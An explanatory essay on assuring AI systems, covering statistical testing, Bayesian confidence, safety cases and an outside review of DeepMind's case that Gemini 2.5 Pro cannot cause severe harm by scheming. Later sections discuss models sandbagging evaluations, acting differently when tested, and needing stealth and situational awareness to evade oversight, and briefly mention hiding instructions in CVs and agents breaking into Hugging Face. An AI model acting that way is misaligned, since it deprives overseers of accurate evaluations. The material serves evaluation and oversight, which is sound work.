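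Engineers still test. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging that extreme reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Engineers get the rest of their confidence from knowing how the software works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this infeasible for AI at present, because nobody understands a model's workings in enough detail. They recommend surrounding the model with simpler components that people can check. For example, an ordinary program could block every rejection letter from the hiring software until a recruiter approves it, and an engineer could verify that program completely.

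This limit affects RobotCorp much more than it affects our employer. To support its 1 in 10,000 claim about the coding agent by testing alone, RobotCorp would need about 30,000 three-month trials without unacceptable harm, or 7,500 years of use. The employer might accept a failure rate below 1 in 100, and it can run the 299 tests needed to support that in a few weeks.

### Combining tests with what one already believes

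The employer usually knows something about the software before testing it. It may have read a decent audit, or talked to another company that has used the same version for a year. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. The employer has no good basis for saying how much more likely a rate of 0.3% is than one of 0.4%.

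Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs instead of a full prior distribution. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a general form of it. The assessor supplies beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as being 50% sure that the failure rate is below some figure, along with the test results and a model of how failures occur. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits those beliefs and reports the least favourable answer.

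Suppose our employer is 50% sure that the software fails at most once in 1,000 applications and has no further opinion about the failure rate. It wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 100, and it runs 299 tests without a failure. The worst case that fits its belief is a 50% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and a 50% chance that it is just over 1 in 100. Of all the rates that would make the claim false, one just over 1 in 100 is the hardest to detect.

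Now imagine 1,000 tools, 500 good and 500 bad. A good tool, which fails once in 1,000 applications, has a 74% chance of passing 299 tests, so 371 of the 500 pass. A bad tool has a 5% chance, so 25 pass. Of the 396 tools that pass, 371, or 94%, are good. The employer can therefore be at least 94% confident in its claim, and the probability q that the software is unsound is at most about 6%.

The result depends heavily on the starting belief:

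| Sure beforehand that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | Highest q after 299 clean tests | Our employer (threshold 10%) | Employer with a good alternative (threshold 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | Not yet | Not yet |
| 50% | 6% | Use | Not yet |
| 80% | 1.6% | Use | Use |

A manager who wants to buy the software can see from this table which starting belief would favor the purchase. She should therefore write down her belief and her reasons before the tests, and someone with no stake in the purchase should read them.

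The method can be surprisingly strict. If the employer had said only that it was 50% sure of a rate of at most 1 in 100, the 299 tests would have added nothing to that confidence. In the worst case, the rate would be either exactly 1 in 100 or very slightly higher, and no realistic number of tests can tell those apart. To benefit from testing, the employer needs some reason to think the software is clearly better than required.

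A single failure would be worse still, because it would reduce the employer's guaranteed confidence to zero, however many clean tests followed. "At most 1 in 1,000" is compatible with believing that, if the software is good, it never fails. One failure would rule that out, leaving only the possibility that the software is bad. The employer could avoid this by stating its beliefs in more detail beforehand, but only if it has evidence for the detail.

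### When the assumptions are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other, that the system stays the same, and that the employer counts every test. Each of these assumptions is hard to satisfy with AI systems.

Suppose the employer tests only typed applications, but 5% of real applicants send a photograph of a paper form, and the software rejects every one of them. The software could pass 299 tests and still fail on 1% of typed applications. Its failure rate in use would then be almost 6%, because 1% of the 95% that are typed plus all of the 5% that are photographed comes to 5.95%. More tests on typed applications would not reveal the problem with photographs. Testing the whole system is closer to real use, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step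 from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation.

Dependence between tests is harder to see. Suppose 300 applications came through 30 recruitment agencies, ten from each, and every agency uses its own template. If the software handles all the applications in a given template equally well or badly, the employer has in effect run only 30 tests, and its upper bound is about 10%, not 1%. Test cases written by a language model may have the same problem, since hundreds of them can be variations on a few ideas.

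Salako and Zhao modelled dependence between tests by letting one failure make the next more likely. In the most extreme case, a system that passes the first test passes all the others, so passing a thousand tests is no more evidence than passing one. Their method lets an assessor state how much she doubts that the tests are independent and calculate the lowest confidence consistent with that doubt. They applied it to the protection system of a nuclear power plant and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

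A repair can also invalidate earlier test results. If the software fails on test 250 and the vendor fixes it, the 249 earlier successes came from a different version, so passing the remaining 49 tests is not enough. With a small change to ordinary software, an engineer might be able to show that the rest of the program is unaffected, but a change to a model or its instructions can alter its answers to applications that have nothing to do with the failure. The employer therefore has to restart the whole series of tests, using new applications because the vendor may have adjusted the software to the old ones. The same applies when the developer updates the underlying model, even if no test has failed.

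Restarting the tests after each repair creates a further risk. A tool with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing 299 tests by luck, but if the vendor's repairs don't work, its chance of passing at least one of five rounds is about 22%. The employer would then be misleading itself in the same way that a developer misleads others by publishing only its best result. The employer can limit this risk by deciding beforehand how many rounds to allow. With two rounds of 368 tests each, the same tool has less than a 2.5% chance of passing each round and less than a 5% chance of passing either.

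The 3/n rule is also little help in estimating what a more skilful person could make a system do, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random. If an employee spends an afternoon hiding instructions in 299 CVs and the software ignores them all, the employer has learned that this employee's tricks don't work, but somebody with more practice may succeed at the first attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to get round GPT-5.5's safeguards, and a tester who gave up after one might have reported that there was no way round them. Similarly, any test of whether a model is capable of something dangerous shows only the minimum it can do, because the tester may have used poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools.

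Finally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. If they do, the bound does not limit how often they fail in ordinary use.

### A test plan for the hiring software

Our employer is mainly worried that the software will reject good applicants because of where they come from. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that one can probe an AI system for bias by running it several times with slightly different inputs, and this suits the employer well. It can submit each application twice, once as the applicant wrote it and once with the signs of the region changed. A plan might look like this:

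| | What the employer decides before testing |
|---|---|
| Sample | 368 applications from good applicants in the region, drawn at random from the past year's warehouse applications, in every format that people use, with one per person and no more from any agency than chance produces |
| Scoring | Run the version on sale, with the settings and database that recruiters will use, on each application and its altered copy, and record whether the software accepts or rejects each |
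| Failure | The software rejects the original and accepts the copy |
| Number of tests | 368 pairs with no failures, to support a failure rate below 1 in 100 |
| Action on failure | Keep the present method of hiring, send the case to the vendor, and allow one more round, after a repair, on 368 new applications |

Somebody has to decide who counts as a good applicant. Two recruiters should reread a random selection of all the applications, without seeing the old decisions or the software's ranking, and a third should decide when they disagree. The disputed cases should stay in the test, even though dropping them would be quicker, because the software is most likely to go wrong on them. Using the people whom the company interviewed last year as the good applicants would repeat Epic's mistake. If recruiters have been overlooking good people from this region, those people would be missing from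 the sample, and the software would pass by agreeing with the recruiters.

Some failures will be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. The employer should count them anyway, because it defined failure in advance. To find out whether the region is causing the failures, it can check how often the software does the opposite, accepting the original and rejecting the copy. If this happens about as often as the failures, the software is probably erratic rather than biased, which is a different fault to report to the vendor.

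If all 368 pairs are clean and the employer was 50% sure beforehand that the failure rate was at most 1 in 1,000, the conservative calculation puts q at no more than about 3.5%, well below the 10% threshold. But even a good tool that fails only once in 1,000 pairs has about a 31% chance of failing the first round. This is acceptable if a failure only delays the purchase by a few weeks, but the employer should tell the vendor about it beforehand so that they don't argue later about whether one failure in 368 is serious.

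Testing the software on past applications cannot reveal how it affects the people who use it. To find out, the employer could first let it rank new applications for a month without showing anyone the results. The four health systems that tested Epic's second version could not hide its alerts, because they depended on them to treat patients. The researchers acknowledged that the alerts might have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated for infection, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. An employer can avoid this problem if its recruiters already manage without the software. After the month, it can show them the rankings and slip a few applications from good candidates into the rejected pile, to see whether the recruiter who is supposed to read every rejection finds them.

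A smaller employer may have only 120 suitable applications. If the system has no failures on those, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 2.5%, and no formula can lower that to 1%. The employer could add applications from a similar company, but would then have to show that the two companies' applicants are alike. Or it could accept the 2.5% bound and work out how many people that failure rate would affect in a year. For a company with so few good applicants from the region, that is about three.

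## Building the argument and measuring confidence in it

By now our employer may have a system card, an audit, some written answers from its vendor and 368 clean tests. None of these shows by itself that the software is safe enough to use. The tests, for example, used last year's applications, so the result applies to next year's applicants only if they write similar applications and the vendor does not change the software. Somebody has to justify both assumptions. A safety case sets out that reasoning alongside the evidence, so that other people can find its weaknesses.

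The British nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers have since written them for military aircraft, cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

### A small safety case

Suppose a housing association receives many thousands of routine emails from its tenants every six months, and about 1,000 urgent ones reporting problems such as gas leaks and floods. It wants to use software built on a language model to read every email and mark the urgent ones, so that staff open those first. If the software marks an urgent email as routine, the email may sit unread for days.

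One common way to write a safety case is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings, evidence is the data that supports them, and arguments connect evidence to claims, or lower claims to higher ones. The association's case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Over the next six months, fewer than 1 in 100 urgent emails will wait more than four hours before a member of staff opens them |
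| Claim 1 | The software will mark fewer than 1 in 200 urgent emails as routine |
| Claim 2 | Staff will take more than four hours to open fewer than 1 in 200 urgent emails that the software has marked correctly |
| Argument from claims 1 and 2 to the top-level claim | An email can be late only if the software marks it wrongly or staff open it late. Assumption A: every email reaches the software without delay |
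| Evidence for claim 1 | The software marked 600 out of 600 past urgent emails as urgent. Assumption B: future emails will resemble these, and the software will stay the same |
| Evidence for claim 2 | In a trial, staff opened 600 out of 600 marked emails within four hours. Assumption C: staff will be no busier than they were in the trial |

Together, the two claims imply that fewer than 10 of every 1,000 urgent emails are late, because the software gets fewer than 5 wrong and staff are late with fewer than 5. The association chose 600 tests because, by the 3/n rule, 600 tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 200.

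*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes a measured claim from a useful one. Here, the measured claim is that the software marked 600 out of 600 past emails correctly, and nobody is likely to dispute it. Claim 1 is the useful claim, because it is about emails that tenants have not written yet. People could disagree mostly about whether the measured claim supports the useful one.

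### Two defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument for it, might be wrong. Barrett and colleagues describe three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater questions the quality of the evidence, while an undercutting one accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. Suppose a colleague reads the association's case and finds two problems:

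- The person who collected the 600 past emails searched the archive for the words "urgent" and "emergency". The software did mark all of them correctly, but this tells the association little about a tenant who mentions a funny smell near the boiler. This defeater is undercutting.
- On the last bank holiday, staff left six marked emails until the next morning. The trial did not include a bank holiday. Claim 2 allows fewer than five late emails in six months, so a single day like this would make it false. This defeater is rebutting.

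The association can answer the first doubt with better evidence. It can search its repair records for 600 jobs that engineers treated as emergencies, and test the software on the emails that reported them. Marking all those emails as urgent would resolve the doubt.

The second defeater is correct, so the association has to change the system, perhaps by having the software phone someone on call during holidays. The association then needs evidence that the person answers.

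Other doubts may not be worth removing. Perhaps two tenants a year report an emergency in a language nobody has tested the software on. The association also has an emergency phone line, so its manager might judge this risk to be small and accept it in writing, which would make the doubt a residual one.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, have developed a stricter method since *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can capture how much confidence a case deserves, and that assessors have to consider the argument in favour, the doubts about it, and any doubts that remain at the end.

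Each step in the argument should, if possible, be valid, meaning that if the lower claims and assumptions are true, the higher claim must be true too. This is why the association needs Assumption A. Without it, an email could be late because it spent a day on a mail server, even if claims 1 and 2 were both true. Writing the assumption down makes the step valid and shows a reviewer where to look for problems. A valid argument can still mislead if, for instance, "urgent" means one thing in the tests and another in the top-level claim.

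Evidence never guarantees a claim about the future, so engineers have to weigh it. They should ask whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. Writing E for the evidence and C for the claim, one measure of this is

log [ P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false) ].

Suppose good software mislabels 1 urgent email in 1,000 and bad software 1 in 100. In a sales demonstration with 20 urgent emails, the good software would make no mistakes 98% of the time and the bad software 82% of the time. A perfect demonstration is therefore only 1.2 times as likely with good software, which makes it weak evidence that the software is good. With 600 emails the chances are 55% and 0.24%, so a perfect result is about 230 times as likely with good software. But if all 600 emails contain the word "urgent", bad software would probably pass too, and the ratio would be close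 to 1.

It is also a mistake to look only at how confident one is after seeing the evidence. If the association was already 95% sure of the software before the demonstration, it would be about 96% sure afterwards, and almost all of that confidence would have come from something other than the demonstration.

Evidence can also be weak because whoever marks the tests makes mistakes. In an example with invented figures, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one passes 33% of the time, largely because the marking is poor. If the engineers first make sure that the program's specification is easy to test against, the 33% falls to 13%. The same worry applies when one language model grades another's answers.

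Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim. The association therefore could not use its case at all until it had resolved the defeater about bank holidays, however good the rest of the case was.

People may accept a residual doubt only if they have assessed the risk and found it small enough. They also need to count such doubts, because many small risks can add up to a large one. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby say that when software engineers review by hand the warnings an automatic checker could not settle, 10 warnings might be acceptable, but not 100. Barrett and colleagues point out that the method does not explain how to assess these risks. Assessing them may be impossible for some AI systems, for example when the doubt is whether a developer would notice a kind of cyberattack nobody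 has yet imagined.

Confidence in a case that meets all these requirements is called indefeasible. This means that the people responsible have considered and answered doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no credible new information would change their decision. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, explains that this is well-justified belief, the best that people can achieve, rather than full knowledge, which would require omniscience.

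The standard depends on how hard people have looked for doubts and on their imagination. If nobody at the housing association had thought of bank holidays, its staff could have sincerely believed that no credible doubts were left.

### Seven components at 99.3%

A manager applying the earlier threshold needs a figure for q, the probability that the top-level claim is false. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate q using Assurance 2.0. They took a published template for arguing that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks, and expanded the part in which the developer claims that it would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

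This claim depends on three others: that monitoring will detect the attack within one day, that the developer will update its safety case within five more days, and that it will then take the model offline within one more. Each of the three has its own assumption, and linking them requires the further assumption that the stages follow each other without delay. The claim has full support only if all seven of these components are true.

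How confident does the developer have to be in each component to be 95% confident in the whole? If the components are independent, one can multiply the probabilities. If p is the confidence in each,

p^7 = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927.

One can also add up the doubts. The doubt about each component is 1 − p, and the total must not exceed 5%, so

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, and p = 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929.

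Either way, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every component. Lower confidence in each quickly becomes much lower confidence in the whole:

| Confidence in each of the seven | Whole, by product | Whole, by sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

Barrett and colleagues also tried less demanding figures, made up for illustration, with confidence in each component between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gave an overall confidence of 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the sum of doubts gave no confidence.

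Probably no one could be 99.3% sure that executives would take a profitable model offline within a day. These seven components are also a small part of the full case. If a case had 50 independent components, all of them necessary, 99.3% confidence in each would give only about 70% confidence overall.

### Why independence matters

The product is correct only if the components are independent, and Barrett and colleagues doubted that theirs were, since the same team and budget might be responsible for all three stages. Bloomfield and Rushby are right, contrary to Barrett and colleagues, that the sum of doubts does not require independence, because the chance that at least one of seven things is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

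Suppose again that the developer is 95% confident in each component. The chance that all seven hold is 65% if no two ever fail together, 70% if they fail independently, and 95% if they always fail together, perhaps because one overworked team gets either everything right or everything wrong. So when an argument needs all its components, a shared cause of failure makes it more likely to hold than multiplying the components' probabilities would suggest.

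When two lines of argument support the same claim, a shared cause of failure reduces the confidence they provide together. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine engineers who want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing makes them 95% confident, and a separate analysis of the code makes them 90% confident. If the two methods have independent weaknesses, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. If the analysis only repeats what the testing covered, confidence stays at 95%.

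Separate lines of argument could therefore help with Barrett's problem, but only if they are independent. The hiring software and the recruiter may not be independent, because the same unfamiliar CV can confuse both.

Bloomfield and Rushby would have assessors multiply the 99.5% by their confidence that the two lines of evidence are independent enough. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, so they conclude that a second line adds little when its independence is doubtful. But 89.5% is less than the 95% the engineers had from testing alone. Learning that the second line may duplicate the first is no reason to trust the first one less, so the engineers would do better to stay at 95%.

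In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use, because both nearly always give very low confidence in the top-level claim, whatever the argument looks like. They now choose a formula for each step according to how its claims are related. They show the results for three claims that have 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the three claims are related | Confidence in the claim above |
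|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61% |
| All are necessary, and each builds on the one before | 76% |
| Each covers a different, equally important part of the risk | 85% |
| Each supports the same claim, and their coverage overlaps completely | 90% |
| Each supports the same claim, and their weaknesses are independent | 99.7% |

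(The third row needs some extra estimates of how likely each claim is if the earlier ones are true.)

The choice of row affects the result here far more than a few percentage points on any of the three claims. Someone can get a high figure just by declaring that the claims are independent lines of argument, so a reviewer should check whether they are before looking at the numbers.

The new method doesn't help with Barrett's example, in which each of the three stages builds on the one before. Bloomfield and Rushby find that multiplying the estimates is exactly right for such a sequence, provided each estimate assumes the earlier stages succeeded. Using the illustrative estimates of 48%, 81% and 56%, they get about 22%.

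### Asking language models for the estimates

All these formulas need a probability for each component, and often there are no data to calculate one from. Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. They had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was well behind the best by early 2025, and prompted them to answer as economists, policy analysts and so on.

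They first tried this on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The model's estimates were better calibrated than the site forecasters' estimates, which means events it rated at, say, 70% came closer to happening 70% of the time. This is encouraging, though good calibration does not require much insight. If 40% of the events in a set happen, someone who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated.

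The researchers then asked about eight defeaters in the cyber case, such as the possibility that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. When they repeated the whole procedure ten times, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Another assessor could therefore repeat it and get similar results, which is rarely possible with a panel of people.

But the experiment did not show that the estimates were correct, because there was nothing to compare them with. Fifty copies of one model learned from the same data and are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Seven of the eight estimates also fell between 62% and 73%, which suggests the procedure could not distinguish these defeaters very well. The exception, at 19%, was the defeater that a model might scheme to get round further training. A newer model might do better, but it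 would need testing on safety-case questions with known answers, and few exist. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to do this work for now, perhaps with help from models.

### Are the numbers too precise?

Many engineers distrust such calculations. In a 2017 study, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence and found that some could produce implausible results. The methods' supporters had mostly illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion.

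Both numerical and verbal statements of confidence can do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers were seriously worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways, which contributed to the disaster. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests calling confidence in a safety case "adequate" when doubts about the case no longer seem significant, but a manager who reads that word might reasonably ask what would have counted as inadequate.

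Bloomfield and Rushby propose calculating confidence only after checking that the argument is sound. They and Barrett's team agree that the earlier formulas are more useful for comparing arguments, or for exploring what would happen if one part were weaker, than for producing a trustworthy final figure.

Suppose the housing association puts its doubt at 2% for each of its two claims, given the evidence, and at 1% for each of its three assumptions. These doubts add up to 7%, so q is at most 7%. It may be lower, because the top-level claim could be true even if part of the argument for it is wrong. If the association's threshold is 10%, it can go ahead.

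Then somebody learns that the vendor updates the software every month. If this raises doubt about Assumption B from 1% to 10%, the total rises to 16%. Neither total is reliable to the nearest percentage point. But the association now knows that it should ask the vendor to keep the same version for six months, and that this matters more than testing another 600 emails.

### Arguments written to confirm a conclusion

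The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made a more basic objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation. If you ask people to argue that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She would prefer them to try to show that the system is unsafe, as engineers do when they analyse hazards. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similarly criticised safety cases for AI for their bad effects on how people think, and argued that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

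The best-known example of this failure is in the Nimrod Review, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published in October 2009. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. A few years earlier, the contractor BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft that left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had shown they were under control, and 30% "unclassified", meaning nobody had settled how serious they were. The risk of fire around a hot-air duct, which was the most likely cause of the accident, was in both groups.

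Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer, a team at the Ministry of Defence, the misleading impression that the work was complete. The team and its independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, both accepted the safety case. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

The ministry was in much the same position as a deployer whose vendor hands over a thick document and says everything is in order. It needed no expertise in aircraft design to ask how many hazards were still open. Under Assurance 2.0, a single unresolved defeater would have been enough to withhold approval.

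Some engineers measure confidence by counting how many defeaters they have resolved. If they have found 50 and resolved 45, they write 45|50, which is called a Baconian probability. A low score is a useful warning, but a high score is only weak evidence that the case is sound, because a case at 99|100 may still contain a fault serious enough to crash an aircraft. A team that looks harder for defeaters may also get a worse score than one that barely looked.

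Supporters of safety cases mostly accept Leveson's diagnosis. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. They propose making the search for defeaters part of the method and keeping the answered ones on file so that a later reviewer can judge the answers. Engineers can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it, which is close to what Leveson wants.

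Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but in a shorter form called "risk cases", which he hoped people would read. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name or a better method would not have helped much at the handover, because the ministry's team did not check what was missing.

### Do AI developers neglect established practice?

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that people working on frontier AI have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use. They first identify hazards, then record what they did about each. The AI literature concentrates on deployment, when a developer argues that its model is safe because tests have not found a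 serious problem. Feakins and colleagues note that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash during tests.

The paper also finds fault with how AI researchers construct their arguments. The template that Barrett's team started from gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. The team produced the seven components above while trying to supply some of that argument, and the result suggests why the template's designers might have preferred to leave it out.

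Feakins and colleagues accept in part the objection that AI is too new for the old methods. They expect many quantitative techniques, including mathematical proofs about software, to work poorly on models whose workings nobody understands. But a developer can keep a list of hazards, or record why it chose one training method over another, without understanding how the model works. The paper's example is a sketch, with two hazards and some controls for each stage of a model's life, so it does not yet show that the old methods would work on a real frontier model.

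The criticism looks right at least about timing, because a safety case for public release would not have covered the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Developers have nonetheless begun to use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, although the Anthropic policy they cite dates from 2024. Google DeepMind has also published the safety case about scheming that RobotCorp's team hoped to build on, and outsiders have reviewed it. The UK's AI Security Institute has researched safety cases since 2024 and published several templates.

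In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. This would move the argument earlier, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, and cover models that a company never releases. The case would be difficult to write because the model would still be changing, and test results from one week might not hold the next. By then the developer may also have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the run. Its staff would have a strong incentive to find their own argument convincing, so someone with no stake in the run would have to judge it.

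## Having outsiders challenge the argument

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders tried to find flaws in a Google DeepMind safety case. Unlike METR in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, these outsiders worked almost entirely from public documents, so a deployer or regulator with no special access could do the same.

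### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind published its case in May 2025. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if the model had aims its developers did not intend. The attraction of this approach is that nobody has to prove the model's aims are good, which is a harder problem. The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
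2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both parts are true, the conclusion follows. A burglar who needs both a key and an alarm code cannot succeed with only the key.

For the first part, DeepMind compared models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. For the second part, it relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests in 50 trials, and had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. Google called the model's awareness "poor" and its stealth "moderate", so the argument depended mainly on the awareness tests.

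The reviewers would have preferred DeepMind to show that the model lacked both abilities. Under DeepMind's argument, a mistake about one ability does no harm if the model lacks the other. But the two mistakes may not be independent, because a model could hide both abilities by deliberately underperforming in tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or four person-months in all. Some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They worked in this order:

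1. They read about safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each of them read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They established what the case covered and which decision it supported, and checked its logic.
4. They drew up their own description of the system.
5. They listed ways in which the system could cause severe harm, and developed four of them.
6. They weighed the test results and looked for counter-examples to the theory behind the argument.
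7. They wrote counter-cases, which argue that the original case does not justify its conclusion.

The reviewers first read alone, which stopped them from settling too early on each other's ideas. Their combined notes from this stage already contained many of the problems in the final review, and the more experienced members found more of them.

This matters to anyone with a small budget. Six people working one day a week for 13 weeks would work 78 days, which would cost £39,000 at £500 a day. That is most of the £50,000 our employer hopes to save with its hiring software. The employer would do better to pay one experienced person for a few days and then decide whether to continue.

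At the end, the team returned to the first notes and found several doubts that nobody had followed up. One was that DeepMind had tested what the model could do but not what it was inclined to do.

### What the case left out

DeepMind did not define "severe harm". It had written in a related paper that society should decide the threshold. That is a reasonable view, but nobody can check a claim about harm without knowing how much harm it covers, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

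DeepMind also did not describe the system, so it was unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. The reviewers' own description listed 11 components, including software that monitors the model and people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one of these, the language model.

It was just as unclear where the system would be used. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within the laboratory or throughout Google, a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search and Android. A fault that would delay a research team by an afternoon could affect billions of people if it got into one of those products.

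DeepMind suggested informally that the case would hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable condition under which it would stop applying sooner. During those months its engineers would be trying to improve some of the abilities that the case needs the model to lack, such as understanding its own situation, which customers want because it makes the model a more useful assistant.

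Finally, DeepMind did not analyse how rigorous the case had to be. The reviewers used the car industry's three scales and rated the possible harm as severe, exposure as potentially high and controllability as uncertain. In older industries, those ratings would call for the strictest methods.

The top-level claim was also worded inconsistently. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but most of the text discussed only harm through scheming. A disaster that the model caused by mistake would contradict the diagram but not necessarily the text.

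### Does severe harm require great stealth?

DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Its diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison. They then looked for counter-examples and chose two:

- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate that the reviewers cite put the cost to the UK alone at up to £2.3 billion.
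- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

At both companies, a bad change made by honest mistake got past ordinary controls and into a system that could do a lot of damage quickly. A misaligned model may therefore not need exceptional stealth to do the same.

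The CrowdStrike example contradicts DeepMind's claim as worded. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it shows how such harm can happen but is not itself an example. DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents, whereas its argument was about deliberate sabotage. Companies make a huge number of changes, and their controls may stop nearly all the dangerous ones, so a saboteur could not count on one getting through, as CrowdStrike's did. To make that reply convincing, DeepMind would need evidence of how often such controls fail.

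The reviewers mention another case only in passing, though it seems more relevant. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader concealed unauthorised bets. He acted deliberately, under a bank's oversight, and the loss was far above the threshold. DeepMind might answer that he was exceptionally good at concealment, but it never defined "top human-level" stealth, so nobody can tell whether he reached that level.

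The claim about situational awareness had similar problems. DeepMind cited two works as evidence of expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of them also discusses alignment failures that do not require it. And a model may not need to work out its situation if its instructions or tools already describe it.

### Three questions about any test

The review's method for weighing test results is its most reusable part. The reviewers asked separately whether the tests measure the right ability (proxy validity), whether the model really did badly on them (performance), and whether the result also holds for the system in use (transfer). They rated the support for each answer on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

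| Claim | Support for it: stealth | Support for it: situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that would matter in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The same results therefore gave moderate support to a narrow claim about the test tasks, but weak support to the claim about deployment that DeepMind needed.

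The awareness tests show why the questions have to be separate. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, and the reviewers thought the eleven amounted to about three different tests. This weakens the argument considerably, because the awareness results had looked like the stronger half of it. A model that understands its situation well might also fail such a test because it gives up easily or uses its tools badly.

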